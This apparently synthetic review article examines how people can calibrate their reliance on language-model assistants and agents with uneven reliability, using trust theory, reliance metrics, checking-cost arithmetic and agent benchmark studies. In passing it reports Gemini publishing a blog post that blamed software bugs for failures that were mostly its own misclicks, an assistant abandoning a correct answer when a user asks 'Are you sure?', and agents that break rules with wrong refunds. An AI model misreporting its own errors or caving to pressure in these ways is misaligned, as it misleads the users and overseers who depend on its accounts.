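# Calibrating human reliance on language-model assistants and agents with uneven reliability

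## What does it mean to rely on an AI system to the right degree?

Language models are AI systems that produce text, including computer code, in response to written requests. People use them as assistants, which answer one request at a time, and as agents, which use tools to complete longer tasks in a series of steps. Both do some tasks almost perfectly and fail at others that look just as easy. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu give an example in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review that Microsoft published in 2024. A user asks an assistant where the Taj Mahal is and gets the right answer. When the user then types "Are you sure?", the assistant apologizes and says the building is in Australia.

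Anyone who knows where the Taj Mahal stands will dismiss this mistake. Someone asking about a clause in a contract may not know enough to spot one, because a wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one. The example comes from an early generation of assistants, but the user's difficulty does not depend on that particular mistake. The user wants to accept good answers without wasting time on them and to catch the bad ones. Calibrated reliance is reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand.

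### Trust and reliance

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed, because pilots, ships' officers and plant operators faced it with automatic controls. They distinguished trust, which is what a person believes or feels about how dependable a system is, from reliance, which is whether the person hands the system a task and accepts, checks or overrides its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research builds on, defines trust as the attitude that another party, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose.

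They defined trust separately from behaviour because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also change what people do. Inferring trust from behaviour would misjudge an operator who trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on, or an employee who distrusts a system but uses it because the job requires it.

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which they linked to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have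 helped them.

In those cases people accepted or rejected a whole machine. With a language model they decide again at every answer, so over-reliance and under-reliance need to be defined for individual answers. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output or never requesting output that would have been correct. This last form is the hardest to study because there is no record of the questions that disappointed users didn't ask.

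### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can fit a system well in one respect and badly in another. Lee and See distinguished three properties of trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in reliability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right thing. Functional specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function or the machine as a whole, and temporal specificity is whether trust follows changes from moment to moment or only the long-run record.

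Suppose an assistant is right 99.9% of the time on one type of task and 90% of the time on another, and a user brings it both types equally often. If the user believes it is right about 95% of the time, any test that compares average belief with average accuracy will find the user well calibrated. But the belief has no resolution or functional specificity. The user applies the same estimate to both types of task, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second.

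Language models often differ widely in reliability between tasks that look alike, which researchers call jaggedness. A pilot can learn to trust one autopilot mode less than another because the modes have names and a display shows which one is on. An assistant's text box doesn't show which functions work and which don't, so users have to work out what the functions are before they can decide how much to trust each one. It is also hard to match trust to reliability over time. Passi and colleagues point out that the same request can produce different output on different occasions, and companies also replace the underlying models.

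Some evidence suggests that people's trust is slow to respond to changes in a system's trustworthiness, even when an experimenter is tracking it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that records a person's trust at each step alongside a running estimate of the system's trustworthiness. One participant without legal expertise, working on a legal task, started with a trust level of 0.658 when the system's score was 0.925. The system's score then fell to about 0.73, but the participant's trust stayed the same, then rose to 0.876 at the fourth step even though the system had not improved. Across all 144 logged steps, people hardly reacted when the system got worse. This pattern matches poor resolution and poor temporal specificity, though the sample is small and the system's score is only an estimate.

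### One score, or a continuing test?

Most studies of trust use a questionnaire. A well-known one, by Jian and colleagues, has 12 items on qualities such as deceit, reliability and integrity. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) traces most later scales back to it. Participants rate each item after using a system, and their ratings yield a level of trust.

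The psychologist Robert Hoffman thinks this misunderstands what trust is. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), he and his colleagues describe trusting as exploration: people try a system out, find where its recommendations hold up and where they don't, and keep revising their view. On this view, a person always holds a mixture of justified trust, unjustified trust, justified mistrust and unjustified mistrust, each toward different tasks, rather than a single level of trust. In one scenario they sketch, a sceptical user gets a good explanation and comes to have justified trust in an image classifier. The classifier then makes a mistake no human would make, and the user starts to doubt all of its output, including the large majority that is correct. With further use, the user moves back toward justified trust. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment would record only the user's final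 level of trust, not these changes.

Researchers use questionnaires because the scales are short, give stable results, and allow comparison across studies. *Metrics for Explainable AI* itself grants that the scales can be reliable. Lee and See concluded that trust "can be measured consistently" and that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. If a dozen questionnaire items can capture an attitude that predicts behaviour, a more elaborate account needs justification.

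When an assistant's reliability is uneven, a person who trusts it on exactly the right tasks and one who trusts it on exactly the wrong tasks could both rate their trust at five out of seven. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly objects that much research still measures trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can actually do. Hoffman's disagreement with Lee and See is narrower than it looks. Hoffman recommends giving people the scale items repeatedly, after individual trials, which is still a questionnaire, and Lee and See describe trust as something that evolves with use. Hoffman and Lee also wrote together on the subject, in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (2009).

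### How experiments measure reliance

Even repeated trust scores do not show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, so experimenters count how often people accept or reject the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that did this. In 20 of them, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they reject.

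Eight of the 22 studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, a figure that is misleading on its own. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right, a participant who accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20 agrees with the AI 80% of the time and makes no errors. A participant who accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones has the same agreement rate, but has accepted 80% of the bad advice and rejected 20% of the good.

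The two error rates count a participant who had already reached the AI's answer as accepting its advice, though the advice changed nothing. About half of the studies therefore measured only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. Researchers have not settled how to combine such pairs of numbers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists some studies that add them, some that take their ratio and some that report them separately. Reporting them separately seems safest, since adding them makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

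Counting outcomes also classes some sensible behaviour as over-reliance. In an example from Fok and Weld, relayed by Passi and colleagues, a person is right 60% of the time on some kind of question and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure should follow the AI, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the count still records over-reliance. Fok and Weld would instead grade the person's strategy by whether they followed the AI where it could be expected to do better. Outcome measures also give the same record for a participant who weighed the advice and one who clicked through it, so they cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out.

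In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed that the usual definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, so they under-relied. Yet when researchers break down the losses, most come from wrong advice that people accepted, so they over-relied. The diagnoses conflict because one word covers two failings: following the AI too often or too seldom, and following it on the wrong occasions.

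Their framework pulls these apart. The reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the person's own answer and the AI's differ. (Where they agree, there is nothing to measure.) Four scores then do the work:

- The baseline is the better of two blind policies, always following the AI or always following oneself.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the one with the better chance.
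- Rm is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is what the real person scored.

Δ is the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI judgement can add. *Reliance loss*, (R − Rm)/Δ, is the share of Δ lost by following the AI too much or too little. *Discrimination loss*, (Rm − B)/Δ, is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases.

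A made-up case shows how much reliance loss and discrimination loss can differ. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time on 60 questions of a recognisable kind, and 40% of the time on the other 40. The ideal policy is to follow the AI on the 60 and one's own judgement on the 40, which gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. Always following the AI gets 70, so Δ is 8. A person who follows the AI on 60 questions picked at random relies on it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so the reliance loss is zero. But this person's expected score is 54, which is 24 below the ideal. The discrimination loss is therefore 24/8, or three times the most that combining the two could gain over always following the AI.

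Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as humans, and varied the explanations it gave. They suspected that explanations made people over-rely. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people in every condition followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from ideal performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so urging them to be more sceptical overall would have helped them very little. The main estimate probably exaggerates the shortfall, because it gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of the experiment's own results, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion. The AI belongs to an earlier generation, but the finding is about how people used its advice.

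All of these measures need a known correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions lack one, and they name Guo and colleagues' framework in particular. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The objection fairly limits what the measures can cover, since nobody can compute an over-reliance rate for advice about whether to change careers. It is less damaging to the aim of calibrated reliance, because open-ended advice still contains claims that are true or false, like the length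 of the path, and the person receiving it still has to decide which of them to check.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Reliance measures grade decisions afterwards. A person with an answer on the screen has to decide what to do next, and a little expected-cost arithmetic helps. Let p be the chance that the work is right, c the cost of checking it, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Accepting the work unchecked costs (1 − p)·L on average. Checking costs c for certain, plus (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L for the errors that slip past the check. Subtracting one from the other, checking is the cheaper course when

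(1 − p)·d·L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. For example, suppose the assistant with two equally common types of task has L = $2,000, d = 0.8 and c = $30. Where p = 0.999, a check costs $30 but prevents an expected loss of only $1.60, so it isn't worth doing. Where p = 0.90, the same check prevents an expected loss of $160, well above its cost.

| Policy | Cost per task, p = 0.999 | Cost per task, p = 0.90 | Average |
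|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 2 | 200 | 101 |
| Check everything | 30.4 | 70 | 50.2 |
| Check only the weak type | 2 | 70 | 36 |
| Check only the dependable type | 30.4 | 200 | 115.2 |

A user who knows only the average reliability, about 95%, should check everything, because a check prevents a loss of 80.8 on average. That user's total loss is 50.2 per task. For a user who knows the *local reliability*, meaning the chance that the system is right on this particular task, the total loss is 36. The difference of 14.2 per task is the value of knowing where the assistant is weak. A warning label, training course or confidence display that only helps the first user tell the two types of task apart can be worth at most that much.

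The bottom row of the table uses as many checks as the row above it but costs more than three times as much, which is even more than never checking. This is another case of discrimination loss, here in how the user allocates effort. A user who misjudges only some tasks also incurs this loss. Mistaking a weak task for a dependable one adds 130 to its cost, while the opposite mistake adds 28.4. With these numbers, a user who checks selectively has to classify about 82% of tasks correctly to match the user who checks everything. Partial knowledge of where a model fails can be worse than none if it encourages people to skip checks.

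The rule leaves out the cost of fixing an error. If the repair costs R, then L − R replaces L. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models a worker who redoes the task after finding an error and may fail at it. Its "verification surplus" is the same comparison with those terms added. The model also raises the question of whose loss L measures. Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm 2,000 but costs the employee who let it through only 200. On the weak type of task, a check then saves the employee an expected 16 but costs 30, so the employee skips it despite knowing how unreliable the assistant is. What looks to the firm like misplaced trust may be a correct calculation of the employee's own costs, and better information about the assistant would not change it.

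Sometimes the best choice is not to delegate. A weak task costs 70 even under the best policy, so a person should do it alone if that would cost less, including the cost of their own mistakes. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, bases the choice on how much work it takes to check an output compared with doing the task. Pulling fields out of a document is slow to do and quick to check, so a tool is worth using even if someone reviews every output. When a task consists mostly of judgement, checking an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching one.

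Checks also vary in depth. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend looking for an error, where the chance of missing it falls exponentially with time spent. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, and the error rate is more than ten times the level at which checking becomes worthwhile. A worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten still checks, but too briefly, and loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the losses from missed errors. A worker who overestimates it by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. The mistake that loses more time looks like efficiency. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six.

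This calculation depends on the error rate, p, which users cannot observe. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile once p falls below 30/1,600, or about 1.9%. A short run of good answers cannot establish that the rate is that low. By the statistical method Lijo uses, a user who wants to be 95% sure needs about 160 consecutive outputs that have passed a perfect check. If each check misses a fifth of the errors, the number rises to about 200. These outputs must all come from the same kind of task, so the user must also be able to tell which tasks are of the same kind.

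## How uneven is the reliability of current models?

Researchers call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do a "jagged frontier". The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to do realistic work unaided, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts.

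Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks within GPT-4's competence, such as thinking up a new shoe for a neglected market and planning how to sell it. Compared with those working unaided, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. Other consultants got a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. They had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the notes contained details that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of those working unaided reached the right answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach it.

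The business case gave the consultants no sign that it was a bad task to delegate. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) sum up the finding in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*: how hard a task seems to people does not predict whether AI can do it.

Dell'Acqua's team picked the business case because GPT-4 got it wrong. The experiment showed that such tasks exist and can mislead professionals, but not how common they are. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the limits it had in 2023 are now only of historical interest. How much a user today gains from knowing an assistant's weaknesses depends on how many tasks it does badly and how badly it does them. Three recent bodies of data give evidence on both.

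### Easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describe a benchmark of 544 prompts for measuring how often current models fail at things that people find easy. They started from social-media posts showing off elementary mistakes by newly released models, and sorted the mistakes by the narrow skill involved, such as following a rule for rearranging symbols or obeying a formatting instruction. They then wrote new prompts for each skill, so that no model could have met the answers in training. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

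Each prompt is based on a "seed" that had to pass two filters. Reviewers had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that it needed no expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. The team also tested the seeds on five models in May and June 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted each seed four times, and the team kept a seed only if at least one of these attempts failed. The final benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts.

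Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best scored between 96% and 98% on the usual measure, pass@1, which is the share of right answers on a single try. With four tries at each family of task variants, these five models got at least one answer right in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a family's variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least consistent.

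The fall from about 97% to 86% is less serious than it looks, because any rule that requires several right answers in a row yields a lower score than a rule that requires one. If a model got 3% of its answers wrong at random, it would get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time, even though it was equally reliable on every task. The stricter score does reflect the experience of someone who relies on a model repeatedly, in a workflow where each error causes problems.

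The filter matters more, because it keeps nearly everything that models find difficult and discards most of what they do dependably. Suppose that all five panel models fail a given seed at the same rate, so that it gets 20 attempts with the same chance of failure. A seed that they fail 20% of the time will get into the benchmark 99% of the time, while one that they fail 0.1% of the time will get in only 2% of the time. The best models' error rate on easy questions in general is therefore presumably much lower than the 2% to 4% measured on the benchmark. The filter is also harsher on the five panel models than on the rest, since only the panel's mistakes could get a seed in. And because reviewers kept the failures that would look most absurd, the benchmark overrepresents the mistakes that make models seem most alien.

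Knowing where models make errors is more useful to a user than knowing their overall error rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though this partly reflects how many of the prompts contain pictures. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped far less with images than with text and symbols. Users can apply this before asking a question by being more careful when the answer depends on looking at something.

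### Agents that succeed on some runs and not on others

A wrong answer from an assistant usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but agents can act on their own mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers don't accept an average success rate as proof that a machine is dependable. It splits reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics, and tests 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

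The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

| Dimension | How they measured it | Recent models compared with older ones |
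|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task: do they end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources? | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | Most models cope well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | The agent rates its own confidence after each task, and the ratings are compared with the results | Better model calibration; mixed results on telling successes from failures |
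| Safety | Another model reads the record of the run and looks for broken rules, weighting each by severity | Far fewer violations |

A run here is the work an agent does between a person's instruction and its final report. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's runs at the same task end the same way, which a success rate alone does not show. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

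Knowing an agent's reliability on each task, rather than just its average, helps users only if reliability varies between tasks. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but fail in different patterns. A patchy agent always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, so its outcome consistency is 1. An erratic agent succeeds on four runs out of five at every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.36. Users can learn which 20 tasks to keep from the patchy agent, but with the erratic agent they face the same one-in-five risk of failure on every task.

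Real agents were inconsistent from run to run as well as uneven across tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from causes users could not see, such as rounding errors and server load. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior varies more.

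Harmless rewording of the instructions could also cause failures, even in agents that recovered well when a tool timed out. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan", and a customer has no way of knowing which phrasing is safer.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability, measured as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would otherwise score well. On safety, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

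The consistency metric makes some progress look like stagnation. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Most people would call that an improvement, but it makes the user's decision harder, because a task that nobody would have delegated is now worth delegating and has to be checked every time. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and its newest models are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 series. It is good evidence that accuracy can rise without consistency rising too, but weaker evidence about how consistent the latest agents are.

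### Success rates on real work

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents succeed at work its own staff give them, rather than at benchmark tasks that researchers chose as tests. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), is subtitled "The jagged frontier", and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures behind it. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

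At those rates, someone who delegates serving code can expect to fix or redo most of it, and has to decide whether the occasional success is worth the effort. For monitoring, the decision is how carefully to check the work.

Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks, which further complicates delegation. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

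OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure the models' improvement alone. The comparison between types of work has the same problem, because people don't delegate at random. If researchers hand over only the serving code they expect an agent to manage, the agent's success rate on all serving code would be below 25%. If they hand over hopeless cases because trying takes little effort, the rate would be above 25%. It's also unclear whether the gap is jaggedness in the strict sense, since serving code may be harder for people to write too.

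How OpenAI counts successes adds more uncertainty. For its earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks there had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for November, so the two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable. But a classifier's mistakes would have to be very uneven to turn equal success rates into 79% and 25%.

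The people who use these agents most also find them uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", but credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping on key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why reliability is uneven

The most common explanation is the way models are trained. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and whatever led to good results is strengthened. This works best when a computer can tell a good result from a bad one. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that this is true of mathematics and programming, where models have improved especially fast. Her counterexample is planning a child's summer, for which parents have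 to fit together camps, dates, reviews and the plans of their child's friends. The task isn't intellectually difficult, but nobody has a simple way to score the result.

Morris and colleagues also suspect that training against specific goals makes models more jagged, which developers could test by measuring jaggedness at successive stages of training. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation badly, because writing serving code had the lowest success rate, well below monitoring a training run, even though code is supposed to be the domain where answers can be checked. Whether a developer has built the check and trained on it may matter more than whether answers can be checked in principle.

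Training models on tasks with checkable answers also doesn't eliminate elementary errors in advanced work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Uneven training data is another possible cause. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that models struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the data included many of the earlier problems or their solutions. When Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis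 someone picked were smaller than average, several models did far worse. Mitchell's examples are clear, but they are old and don't show what current models can do. The sensitivity to rewording that Rabanser and colleagues measured in 2026 is better evidence that a form of the problem persists.

Sometimes the model lacks information rather than ability. Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown University who manages research grants through several awkward websites. The written guidance is partly out of date, and doing the job requires knowing whom to phone for an exception. A codebase, by contrast, is text that a user can paste into a model's input. Two tasks can therefore seem equally hard to an experienced employee who knows the background, but differ greatly in difficulty for a model that has only the request. Unlike a gap in training, missing context is something the user can often supply.

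Current models are also weak at perception. Toner recalls a public experiment in which several agents competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post blaming its troubles on software bugs. According to an editor's note, all but one of the bugs were cases of Gemini clicking in the wrong place. This was an earlier model, but *Humanity's First Exam* found perception to be the main weakness of its successors as well. Morris and colleagues trace this pattern to Moravec's paradox, the observation from the 1980s that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which people do without effort.

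Some of these explanations help users more than others. Users can notice that a question involves a picture, or that the answer depends on something the model hasn't been told, but nobody outside the company knows which tasks its developers trained the model on.

### Will the unevenness last?

Toner thinks the unevenness will last, at least for longer than many people in AI expect. She argues that AI may keep improving quickly while staying bad at things that matter, because the causes of unevenness will disappear at different speeds. She adds two causes to the list above: some settings contain people who are trying to trick the model, and some work requires a body. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks.

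In Mitchell's view, jaggedness arguably comes from the nature of language models, which learn by predicting text, whereas people learn by exploring a world they have a stake in. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If she is right, developers can fix any particular failure by training on it, but new failures will keep appearing in areas the training didn't cover.

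The opposing view is that jaggedness is temporary. Toner finds this view most clearly expressed in a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which draws a straight line from GPT-2 as a preschooler, through GPT-4 as a clever high-school student, to an automated AI researcher. A further argument for this view is that once AI can do AI research, it can find and fix its own weaknesses, including those that human developers never got round to fixing.

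There is good evidence that particular gaps close fast. When GAIA came out in 2023, people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. Margondai and colleagues note that agents' scores have risen substantially since then, and they describe the human advantage as shrinking benchmark by benchmark. Morris and colleagues give a small example of measured jaggedness falling. They measure how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task, and call the spread of those numbers a "jaggedness index". Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, and the index fell to 0.91.

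Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues call the example illustrative. The index was also almost bound to fall as the visual score caught up, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 possible points on the mathematics test. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47. As scores approach a benchmark's maximum, measured jaggedness shrinks whether or not it shrinks on the harder work that people have moved on to.

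The scores on *Humanity's First Exam* are also weaker evidence of fading than they look. The best models score 96% to 98% on prompts picked because models had failed them, but one failure in 20 attempts was enough to include a seed, and a model that fails at that rate already scores 95%.

The argument from automated research is harder to dismiss, because part of it may already be happening. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged AI assistance likely to explain most of the acceleration. Toner would expect the fastest progress on such tasks, and the gains may not carry over to work with vaguer goals. If they do, her argument becomes much weaker for work done on a computer, though not for robots. Otherwise, faster research will widen the gap between the models' strong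 and weak areas.

For now, the evidence favours Toner's view over the shorter horizon. Failures on short, self-contained questions are becoming rare, and people who cite last year's mistakes as proof of a permanent limit have often been wrong. But agents' reliability is still uneven. Their success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, yet that autumn they were still three times as likely to succeed at one kind of research work as at another.

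## How do people guess where a model will succeed?

A user who has seen an assistant answer a few questions has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, x′. Someone who watches an assistant solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to do school mathematics, but may conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

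### A better model that does worse in use

A benchmark has a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the share of the set that question x makes up, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model's score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

In everyday use, people pick the questions, and what they pick depends on what they believe about the model. So Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among those that people give to model f:

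Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A model that correctly answers every question another model does scores at least as high on any benchmark, but it can still get a smaller share of questions right in use, because the questions people choose to ask depend on the model.

Their example compares two models that never fail at arithmetic. The basic model can do nothing else. The advanced model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users of the basic model learn its limits, ask it only arithmetic questions and get only right answers. Users of the advanced model conclude that it can do mathematics. If they ask it ten questions of each type, it gets ten of the thirty wrong. Its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the basic model, even though it is at least as good on every question.

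Those users also get 20 right answers instead of 10, which the formula doesn't reflect because it only measures accuracy on the questions people delegate. Suppose a right answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does k units of harm. The basic model then has a net benefit of 10 and the advanced model has a net benefit of 20 − 10k. The advanced model leaves its users worse off only if k is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

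### What people infer from one answer

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which includes many reasoning puzzles.

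When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs changed nobody's estimate, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change estimates, and used more of those. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT picked out the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People's guesses therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

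Wrong answers influenced people's expectations of a model more than right ones. The average chance that people would revise their expectations, as estimated by BERT, was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

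These inferences sometimes failed badly. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then got a basic sum wrong. It also correctly tracked where one player ended up after a series of swaps in a football match, but failed on an almost identical question about another player. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a similar problem called "potemkin understanding", in which a model may define "metaphor" correctly but do badly at recognizing metaphors in a text. A person who understood the definition would find them easy to recognize.

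Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe about each. A model scores higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong. Wrong answers count for more when the user needs more certainty before delegating. For a user who delegates at 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For a user who requires 99%, Alpaca was best at 0.392 and GPT-4 worst at 0.379. They concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

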